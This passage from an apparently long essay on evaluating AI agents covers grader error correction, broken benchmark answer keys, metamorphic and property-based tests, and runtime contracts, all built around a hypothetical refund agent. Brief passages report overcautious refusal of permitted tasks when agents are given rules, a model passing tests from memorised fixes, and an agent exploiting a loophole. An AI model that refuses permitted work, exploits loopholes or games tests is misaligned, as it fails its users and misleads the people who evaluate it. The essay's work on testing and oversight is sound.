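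If the grader's errors are independent, repeated trials make them worse. A perfect agent would have a measured pass^8 of 0.95^8 = 0.66, and an agent that always failed would have a measured pass@8 of 1 − 0.70^8 = 0.94. If the errors always fell on the same tasks, those two figures would be 0.95 and 0.30.

### What the correction costs

To find a grader's sensitivity and specificity, a team needs experts to grade some of the same trials by hand. Those estimates are uncertain too, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected score:

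SE² = [g(1 − g)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m_1 + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_0] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of trials that only the language model graded, and m_1 and m_0 are the numbers of real successes and real failures in the hand-graded set. Grading more trials by machine shrinks only the first term. If the experts graded 100 successes and 100 failures, the 95% interval around a true rate of 60% would run from about 53% to 67%, even with unlimited machine-graded trials.

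The experts could have reached the same precision without the language model by grading 200 randomly chosen trials and reporting the share that succeeded. The model's verdicts help only if it is more accurate than it is here. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity breaks even when both are about 85%. That figure is for an agent that succeeds half the time, which is the most favourable case.

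A simpler correction would subtract the average gap between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Lee and colleagues warn that this is inaccurate when the success rate changes. If the hand-graded trials came from an old version with a true rate of 60%, the gap is 9 points. A new version with a true rate of 90% would score 88.5% before correction and 79.5% after it, so the team would miss about a third of the improvement. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true 90%.

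But that formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when the rates differ, the correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose both versions succeed in 80% of trials, but the new one writes more convincing messages when it fails, which lowers the grader's specificity from 0.70 to 0.50. The grader passes 82% of the old version's trials and 86% of the new version's. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives 80% and 86%, so a false gain of 4 points becomes one of 6. To prevent this, experts have to grade some trials of each version, which means more human work every time the agent changes.

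### Agreement with people, and with itself

Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. None was accurate enough to make the corrected scores more precise than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Chatbot Arena result probably understates the judges' ability, because visitors with different tastes might vote differently on the same pair of answers.

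Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are narrow. The language model that graded bookkeeping in APEX-Accounting matched human experts on 97.1% of criteria. The two results aren't directly comparable, but graders can agree more easily on whether a ledger contains a specific entry than on which of two essays is better.

OpenAI compared AI reviewers with experts on a harder job, finding faults in a benchmark's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions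 pass, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, the comparison doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

A single agreement figure can also be misleading. If an agent succeeds in 95% of trials, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but never catches a failure. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal this, because the grader's specificity would be zero.

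Teams can measure a grader's consistency by running it several times on the same trace. If the verdicts vary at random, a majority vote helps. For example, if the grader passes each bad trace 30% of the time, the majority of five verdicts will pass it only 16% of the time, which raises the specificity from 0.70 to 0.84. Barr and colleagues note that repeated sampling can give any desired confidence in a verdict, provided that the oracle is reliably better than chance on each case. But a grader could also have a specificity of 0.70 because it always passes the same 30% of bad traces, perhaps because it accepts any claim to have verified the customer. A majority vote would not improve that grader, because it gives the same verdict on a trace every time.

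### When the answer key is wrong

Graders written in code don't vary from run to run, but they can still be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the airline's policy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also mentions dates in the past that made the requested action impossible.

When Rabanser and colleagues excluded these tasks, the agents' accuracy rose considerably and their calibration, the match between stated confidence and success, improved. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A wrong answer key can also let an agent pass by doing the wrong thing. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard for the original set has a score of 58.8%, or about 29 tasks, so it must have passed some of the faulty ones.

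CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, is a well-known example of a test with a faulty grader. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some descriptions were ambiguous, and some results depended on chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. But fixing these problems explains only part of the increase, because the model also ran in a different agent program the second time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page gives it 42.22% with the original program, and the *Claude Code* page gives it 77.78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own program. If the second score predates the grading repairs, as seems likely, the change of program added about 36 points and the repairs about 17. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also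 credits both changes.

Programming benchmarks have had similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a tool show Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

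These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model found difficult. The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. That was still enough to matter, because the best published score was 80.9%, and a model that solved everything except those 82 would have scored about 84%.

Some models passed tests that a correct solution would normally fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A well-engineered solution without that parameter would fail, so the test favored models that remembered the original fix.

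OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after the later audit, when it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least ten percentage points of their score came from broken ones.

In all of these cases, the reviewers could agree that something was wrong with the test. Opus 4.5 failed the τ²-bench flight booking task by finding a loophole that helped the customer. That case is less clear because the task didn't say whose interests should come first. Improving the grader can't settle it until someone decides what the agent is for.

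### What a good task needs

Anthropic's main requirement is that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. The experts should also be able to complete the task themselves. The kettle task doesn't meet this standard yet, because one expert might think a late delivery calls for a $40 refund and another might think it doesn't qualify for a refund at all. The shop has to settle this in its policy before anyone can grade the agent.

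The task description should also state everything the grader checks. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in which agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. Agents that followed the instruction did worse than those that ignored it.

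A reference solution, which is a known answer that passes every grader, proves little more than that the task is possible. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified has one because the tests came with the original programmers' fix, which is partly why the tests required incidental details of that fix. A second solution by someone who hasn't seen the first is a better check that the grader accepts different good answers. A few deliberately bad traces would check that it rejects wrong ones. For the refund agent, the graders should reject a trace with a $55 refund, one with a refund before the identity check, and one with a confirmation message but no refund.

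The set of tasks also needs to include both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built evaluations for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that required a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Without the second kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored well. Tests for a refund agent similarly need both customers who are entitled to a refund and customers who aren't. Otherwise, an agent could pass by always paying or always refusing.

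Expert review doesn't catch every fault. Three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faults became visible only when strong models kept failing. Anthropic therefore reads traces regularly to see whether each failure was fair. Someone should read passing traces too, because the test may have accepted incomplete work. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that o3 had often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

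## Do property-based and metamorphic tests work on agents?

Property-based testing works well for rules about what an agent may do. A property covers a whole class of tasks, so nobody has to write an answer key for each one. For example, the rule that no refund may exceed the payment applies to every order a shop could receive, so a program can generate thousands of orders and check the rule on each without anyone working out the right refund. Metamorphic tests, which compare an agent's behaviour on two requests, are less reliable when they depend on someone being sure that the requests mean the same thing.

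### How property-based testing works

The best-known tool of this kind comes from Claessen and Hughes, in *QuickCheck* (2000), and tests programs written in the language Haskell. The programmer supplies a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property that should hold for all of them. The tool then searches for a counterexample. For the refund function, the test could look like this:

```
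for all whole numbers paid, requested from 0 to 9999:
    refund = allowed_refund(paid, requested)
    assert refund <= paid and refund <= requested
    assert refund == paid or refund == requested
```

A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the first assertion but not the second. Together, the assertions allow only the smaller of the two amounts, so they specify the function completely without giving the answer for any particular input.

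Suppose a programmer stores the amounts as text by mistake, so the function compares them alphabetically. The generator might find that a customer who paid $731 and requested $5,208 gets $5,208, because "5" comes before "7". Most tools then shrink the counterexample by trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still fail. The smallest failing case is a payment of $2 and a request for $10, and this simpler case makes the fault much easier to guess.

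Property-based tests work on random output if the property holds for every permitted result. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent write property-based tests for 100 Python packages. One test found a bug in NumPy by checking that random numbers from a certain distribution were never negative. The researchers checked 50 bug reports by hand, and 56% described real bugs. Some of the others were based on a wrong property. For example, one test required a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday, but the package's maintainers replied that the other weekdays were intentional and came from differences between calendars.

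### Comparing two runs

Some properties relate the results of two runs. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that gives two different values has a fault. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and the method dates from 1998. In symbols, for inputs x_1 and x_2 and a program f,

R_i(x_1, x_2) ⇒ R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)),

which means that if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another.

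Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example from a language model in *LLMORPH*. They told GPT-4o that the area in which a glacier forms is a cirque, and asked it to use only that information to say what geological features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown". When they added random spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". They count "unknown" as correct, but the test doesn't depend on that, because extra spaces shouldn't change any answer.

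A program can satisfy these relations and still be wrong. For example, a sine function that always returned 0 would pass the test above.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, traces this kind of testing for language software to CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, much like a unit test. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. The right kind depends on what the program returns. Replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review shouldn't change a verdict of "positive", but it could reasonably raise a score out of ten.

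### Four properties for a refund agent

Suppose the shop refuses refunds more than 30 days after purchase. It could write these four properties, with thresholds of its own choosing.

| Property | Statement | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Each refund follows a successful identity check of the same customer | Must never fail |
| Amount | All refunds on an order add up to no more than the payment | Must never fail |
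| Invariance | Rewording requests lowers the success rate by at most 2 points | Holds with a stated probability |
| Direction | The agent refunds at least 95% of valid requests 29 days after purchase, and at most 2% of the same requests after 31 days | Holds with a stated probability |

The amount rule checks the total refunded because two $25 refunds for a $40 kettle would each pass a check on single refunds. The shop could also turn part of the last property into an absolute rule by forbidding all late refunds.

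The wording of the rule about steps also matters. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes a "Before" rule from a "Seq" rule. The shop needs the Before rule, which requires an earlier identity check only if the agent issues a refund. The Seq rule requires both steps to happen, so an agent that correctly refused a refund would break it.

An agent that refuses everyone satisfies the Before rule, the amount rule and invariance, and only the direction property catches it. A test of a working agent can also look stronger than it is. If the agent issues refunds in only 12 of 300 trials, only those 12 test the identity rule. Claessen and Hughes let programmers see how their generated inputs are distributed, and a team testing an agent should likewise count the trials in which each rule applied.

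Rules about traces can be more complex than these. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses them in temporal logic, which adds operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. For example, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some later point. Code can check this rule against a trace without a language model as judge. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that searches the files and an agent that answers from memory give identical answers, so a test can distinguish them only by their traces.

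Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Every model met the requirement on the overall order of calls less often than any other requirement. They combine the rules into a weighted compliance score and also use the rules to block calls while the agent runs. As with partial credit, a team should report the identity rule separately.

### Many inputs or many trials?

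When a generator tests ordinary code, it runs each input once. An agent might break a rule on only some inputs, and on those only some of the time, so a team has to divide its budget between new inputs and repeated trials. If q is the probability of a violation on a randomly generated input, then the chance that m inputs with r trials each reveal no violation is

(E[(1 − q)^r])^m,

where E is the average over inputs. For a fixed total of m × r trials, this is lowest when r = 1. Suppose 2% of requests can trigger an overpayment, and the agent overpays on half of its attempts at those. With 200 trials, trying 200 requests once each has an 87% chance of revealing an overpayment. Trying 20 requests ten times each has only a 33% chance, because most sets of 20 contain none of the dangerous requests.

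A single overpayment disproves the amount rule, no matter how many other trials pass. One failure is much weaker evidence against a property that only has to hold 95% of the time, since an agent exactly at that threshold would fail one trial in 20 on average. The measured failure rate also depends on the generator. If it deliberately produces many requests near the 30-day limit, the measured rate won't match the agent's failure rate with real customers.

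An invariance test can't rely on a single comparison, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with either wording will succeed with one and fail with the other in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The team therefore needs to know how often the agent's results differ between runs with the same wording. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes this control as one of its eight transformations, an "identity" transformation that leaves the problem unchanged.

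Even with a control, testing invariance takes many trials. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88% would take about 4,200 trials of each wording, according to the formula for unpaired regression tests. Using the same tasks for both wordings and comparing the results task by task would reduce that number.

### Shrinking a failure that comes and goes

Suppose the agent overpaid a customer who had three orders and two payment cards, wrote angrily, and asked for more than the kettle had cost. A shrinking tool would remove these details one at a time and check whether the agent still overpays, so that a developer can see which ones matter.

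If a request causes an overpayment in 10% of trials, a simpler request that is just as likely to cause one will pass a single trial 90% of the time. The testing tool would then wrongly treat the detail it removed as necessary for the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overpayment, it needs to run each simplified request 29 times. Trying 50 simplifications could take up to 1,450 trials, or $7,250 at $5 a trial.

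Repeating trials creates a different problem if the agent also occasionally overpays for unrelated reasons. With a background failure rate of 1%, a harmless request has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. If it does fail, the tool would keep simplifying it and could end with a very short request unrelated to the original failure. The tool should instead compare failure rates and keep a simplification only if the agent still fails about as often as before. Wald's sequential test could make this comparison with fewer trials. The final request also needs a fresh set of trials, because the tool selected it for having failed.

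The original trace shows the overpayment, so the shop doesn't have to shrink anything to know that the agent broke the rule. Shrinking only helps explain the failure, and reading the trace may take less work.

### What half a million tests found

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest experiment with metamorphic relations on language models. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and built a tool, LLMorph, that implements 36 of them. Some add typing errors or irrelevant sentences to the input, and others paraphrase it or add a negation. They applied the 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and judging how positive a review is. Altogether they tested 561,267 groups of related inputs.

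The models violated the relations in 18% of groups on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. Violation rates varied far more across relations, from about 0% to 80%, than across models.

The inputs came from datasets with known answers, so the researchers could also see what the relations missed. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of groups, and the relation flagged only around a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a passage often misunderstands the altered version in the same way. In another 11% of groups, the relation failed although the original answer was right. This usually points to an error on the altered input, which an answer key for the originals would have missed.

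Three of the researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They had sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered too much or too little. One relation introduced a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which could make the question unanswerable. Other false alarms came from the software comparing the answers, which treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, although both are true.

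To see whether chance explained the violations, Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing groups nine more times. In 62% of them, the relation failed in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it failed every time. Their conclusion that inconsistent results are not a major concern seems too optimistic, because more than a third of the violations appeared in half of the runs or fewer, and they didn't rerun groups that had passed the first time.

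Rerunning didn't separate real faults from false alarms either. Among the violations examined by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. For false alarms caused by a badly altered input, the figure was 46%, because every run used the same altered question, whose meaning had changed.

These models are old, and each test checked a single reply rather than an agent using tools. Comparing free text should be less of a problem for agents that change a database, since a test can compare the final records. The problem could be worse than in this study if a team compares agents' messages by similarity, because "we have refunded $40" and "we have refunded $55" are almost the same sentence.

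### Tests of agents over many steps

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies metamorphic relations to agents by comparing end states. If a booking request is reworded, the agent may take different steps and word its replies differently, but the same booking must exist at the end. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of trials with unchanged instructions and 88.1% with paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. That is 14 more failures in 160 trials, and with only 20 tasks, a few difficult ones could account for most of them.

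Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten much newer models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which involves using a variety of software. Of two models that both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%.

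Only the irrelevant additions are close to an invariance test. When a change removes something essential, the agent has to notice and ask for it, which is a useful skill but a different one from ignoring a change of wording. Irrelevant additions did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information did the most on Toolathlon.

An agent can fail an unchanged task on its second attempt, so Xu and colleagues go too far when they attribute any difference within a single pair of runs to the change they made. This affects their analysis of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task and failed the altered one. Because they chose cases where the first run succeeded, some of the later failures must be due to chance. The average drop across ten models is much harder to explain by chance.

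A relation can also serve as a regression test. Bhardwaj proposes measuring how often an agent violates it before and after an update, and treating a significant rise as evidence that the agent got worse. One of Bhardwaj's relations is that shuffling the order of the agent's tools shouldn't change the result. Some faulty pairs are tolerable in this use if both versions are tested on the same pairs. A badly worded paraphrase will often cause a false alarm in both versions, so it adds less to the difference between their violation rates than to either rate.

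### Is a paraphrase really the same request?

The main objection to invariance tests is that two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing. "I bought it on 3 March" and "I bought it about a month ago" are close enough in conversation, but a refund agent can tell only from the first whether the 30-day limit has passed. An agent that treats them differently may be following the policy correctly. The same problem occurs even with code, whose meaning is far more precise. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of fault-detection tools which found that many published edits that were supposedly harmless changed what the code did.

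Researchers check for this in several ways. De Zarzà and colleagues checked their altered problems by hand. Xu and colleagues had a second language model check that each altered task kept its original goal and remained solvable, and they regenerated any that failed. Cho and colleagues relied on preliminary checks and then examined the violations, which shows how many were false alarms but can't reveal bad pairs that passed.

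*AgentRobustBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit its paraphrases, scoring 50 pairs of each type from 1 to 5, where 5 means identical intent and information. All 50 paraphrased requests got a 5, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with up to 6% of paraphrases changing the meaning. That many could explain a drop of several points in an agent's success rate. GPT-5.4 may also miss the same ambiguities as the model that wrote the paraphrases.

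A large effect is harder to dismiss. If rewording reduced an agent's successes by a quarter, a 6% share of faulty paraphrases could explain only a minor part of the loss. But a test can preserve the meaning and still be unrealistic. To test how agents handle changes in format, Rabanser and colleagues turned a question about Paris into "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The new wording keeps the facts, but people are unlikely to write it.

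A shop can avoid much of the difficulty by checking that each paraphrase keeps the facts its policy depends on. It can generate every request from a record of the item, amount and purchase date, then reject any paraphrase that omits one of them or makes it vague. The direction property needs no paraphrase if the agent looks up the purchase date in the database. The test changes that date from 29 to 31 days ago, keeps the customer's message the same, and checks the database for a refund. The change and the check are then as exact as in the sine example, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the agent.

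## Can an agent be held to a contract?

Programmers can write a contract that a refund tool keeps on every call, but they can usually show only that the agent calling the tool keeps its own contract with some probability. The clauses of an agent's contract resemble the properties a team tests before release, but software keeps checking the contract while the agent deals with customers.

### Clients and suppliers

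Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract in the 1980s, along with the programming language Eiffel. Every call from one piece of code to another has a client, which makes the call, and a supplier, which does the work. A precondition is what the client must make sure of before the call. A postcondition is what the supplier must then deliver, and an invariant is something the supplier must leave true after every call. Here is a contract for the shop's refund tool, in which "old" means the value before the call:

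```
refund(order, amount)
    requires   verified(order.customer)
    requires   0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
    ensures    order.refunded == old(order.refunded) + amount
    invariant  0 <= order.refunded <= order.paid
```

Suppose the kettle customer has paid $40 and received nothing back. A call to refund $55 breaks a precondition, so the client is at fault and the tool isn't required to do anything. If the client correctly asks for $40 and the tool records $45, the tool is at fault. A broken invariant is also the tool's fault, because clients can change the record only through the tool. The programmer can therefore tell from the failed clause which code to inspect.

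Tools sometimes break their side of the contract. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the advertised behavior of the tools in four agent benchmarks with their actual behavior. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a health records system, the tools for writing to a record change nothing. An agent that calls one correctly has still kept its side of the contract.

Meyer also said that a replacement supplier may require no more of its clients than the original did and must deliver at least as much. A new refund tool that also required a manager's approval would break every client written for the old one, but a tool that accepted the same calls and also emailed a receipt would not. A programmer can check whether a replacement follows this rule by comparing the two contracts, without reading any of the clients.

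### Checks around the tool

Meyer meant the checks mainly as a way to find bugs. The client is responsible for meeting the precondition, and once programmers trust the whole program, they can switch the checks off to make it run faster. An agent can't be trusted in this way, because it may request a $55 refund at any time. The shop has to treat its calls like input from the public and leave the checks on, so that the tool rejects an excessive refund whatever the model does.

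This guarantee depends on the code being correct. If two calls for $25 arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check before either updates the record, unless the tool handles them one at a time. The agent may also have another route to the money, such as a tool that issues store credit or one that edits the database directly. The function that checks whether a customer is verified has to read a record written by the identity service rather than accept the agent's word, which could be wrong.

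*WebAgents* (2026), which proposes a system for running agents across the web, tests such checks with 716 injected violations of the system's contracts, in eight families, and 295 legitimate cases. The system blocked every violation and accepted every legitimate case. *WebAgents* also reports results with components disabled one at a time. Without the run-time checks on actions, the system blocked only 30% of the violations those checks were meant to catch. The corresponding figure without the output checks was 17.9%. The violations came from templates based on the system's own declared guarantees, and simple stand-ins replaced outside services. The results show that the checks work as designed, but an attacker or a model's error might get around them in a way the declared guarantees don't cover.

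No check on the amount can stop the agent from paying $40 to a customer who isn't entitled to a refund, so the shop has to rely on the agent not to do it.

### Contracts that hold with some probability

Bhardwaj, who also wrote the regression-testing tool AgentAssay, adapts Meyer's idea to agents' behavior in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026). A contract contains preconditions, invariants on the agent's state, limits on its actions, and recovery steps. Each invariant or limit is either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint, such as issuing a refund before an identity check, breaches the contract. The agent may violate a soft constraint, for example by replying curtly, if it recovers soon enough.

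Three numbers define how well an agent must comply. Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t of a session, and C_soft(t) the share of soft ones. Provided that the preconditions held at the start, an agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) if

- with probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step, and
- with probability at least p, every time C_soft(t) falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

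With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, at least 99 sessions in 100 must be free of hard violations. If the contract has ten soft constraints, the agent may break one at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to correct this. The definition is lenient, because an agent can repeatedly break two soft constraints for three steps and behave well for one, and still satisfy the soft clause as long as the session ends on a good step.

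In theory, recovery makes a large difference. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a slip. If it recovers from 95% of its slips, the chance that it recovers from all of them is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. But this applies only to faults that the agent can undo. An apology may make up for a curt reply, while the shop can't count on getting back money it paid to the wrong person. For hard constraints, the figure is therefore still 36.6%.

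The experiments behind the proposal consist of 1,980 sessions of financial advice, all on the same ten tasks. The main experiment used seven models from six companies in 420 sessions of six turns each. In half the sessions, the model saw the contract's rules in its instructions, GPT-4o-mini judged each reply against 12 constraints, and the software asked for a new reply if the model broke a soft constraint. In the other half, the model saw no rules.

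Agents with the contract satisfied 82.9% of soft constraints on average, compared with 98.2% for agents without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have been missed. But the paper also describes applying the same evaluator to both groups, which should have revealed those violations in both. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) concede in the August sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, that the baseline detects almost no soft violations "by construction". Either the agents behaved worse with the contract or the two groups were measured differently. Neither explanation supports the claim that the contract improved compliance with soft constraints.

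Compliance with hard constraints rose slightly, from 96.1% to 97.3%. The software logged hard violations but didn't correct them, so the gain probably came from telling the models the rules. These percentages are averages over individual checks, which makes them look much better than p would. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 94.6% of hard constraints under the contract but averaged 1.93 hard violations per session, and a single violation is enough for a breach.

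Two other results deserve little weight. Bhardwaj reports 600 independent sessions in an experiment that removed parts of the contract, but each model's average score for drifting from the contract is identical to three decimal places under all five versions. Independent sessions of a stochastic agent would almost never produce such closely matching averages. The enforcement software found every violation in a benchmark of 200 artificial traces, but those traces already contained the relevant facts, such as whether a message revealed private data. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the benchmark tests only whether the software applies its own rules consistently.

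### Several agents in a row

Two components with ordinary contracts work together if both keep their contracts and anything that satisfies the first one's postcondition also satisfies the second one's precondition. When agents keep their contracts only some of the time, how often the pair works also depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

Suppose one agent verifies the customer, a second decides on the refund and a third writes to the customer, and each keeps its contract 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three succeed in 0.95³ = 85.7% of cases. If no two of them ever fail on the same case, the failures add up to 15% and the chain succeeds 85% of the time. If they always fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time. In general, for m agents with success rates p_1 to p_m,

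max(0, p_1 + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_m).

The range is narrow for three good agents but soon becomes useless for worse ones. With four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower limit is zero.

Bhardwaj's first paper multiplied the agents' rates, assuming that the agents fail independently. To test that assumption, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code checked both agents' work. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second used the same model, a smaller one from Mistral, or one from Google.

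| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed in 90% of the cases where either did. Using different models weakened the link between their failures only somewhat, and choosing models from different companies made no consistent further difference. Bad work from the first agent could explain part of the link by spoiling the second agent's input. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output.

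Shared failures help in a chain where both agents have to succeed. If the two Mistral agents failed independently, both would succeed in 38% of cases, but they did so in 60%. If the shop instead adds a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, shared failures make that check much less effective. Multiplying the failure rates suggests that a mistake gets past both agents in 14.6% of cases, but the real figure is 36.3%.

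These models failed more than a third of the time, so the percentages won't carry over to stronger ones. In a further run, Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent also failed all 33. A team that can run its whole chain on the same cases can count how often the chain succeeds, without assuming anything about dependence. If it has only run smaller groups of the agents together, it can use Bhardwaj and colleagues' method to calculate the lowest success rate consistent with those results. For four agents and 717 tasks, this minimum was 24.6% using the results for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three. All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of the tasks.

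### Contracts over a sequence of actions

A precondition on one call can't express a rule that depends on what happens later, such as a shop's requirement that the agent send a confirmation after each refund. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, which checks such rules against the sequence of tool calls, in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that the authorisation service returns valid information, and a guarantee about the agent. ContrAgent translates both into small state machines that advance with every event, so it doesn't need a language model as judge, and neither does AgentLTL.

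While a session is still running, a rule may be broken for the moment but not for good, so ContrAgent has three verdicts:

- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee, and nothing it does later can repair that.
- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good, so the agent isn't to blame.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened, though the agent may still have something left to do.

When a refund has no confirmation yet, the verdict is ACTIVE because the agent can still send one. If the session ends before it does, the verdict becomes FAIL. An excessive refund fails immediately. ContrAgent checks each call before the tool runs, rejects it if it breaks the contract, and returns a short explanation so the agent can try something else.

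Prohibitions therefore have stronger guarantees than duties. Software can block a forbidden refund, but it can't make a model write a confirmation. ContrAgent can reject the agent's other actions until it complies, or remind it before the session closes, but the agent may still not write the confirmation. A shop that needs certainty could have the refund tool send the confirmation itself.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others.

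| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the instructions made the agent refuse too often, especially when there were many rules. It completed only 18% of the permitted tasks that had ten or more constraints. The comparison favours ContrAgent in one respect, because SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that converts easily into contracts, while most companies' policies are vaguer. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

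The same contracts can be used to grade recorded traces. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 passed all four trials on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking at least one procedural rule. This sounds worse than it is, because in at least 97% of the passing traces the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid but would rarely harm anyone.

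### Who decides that the work is done?

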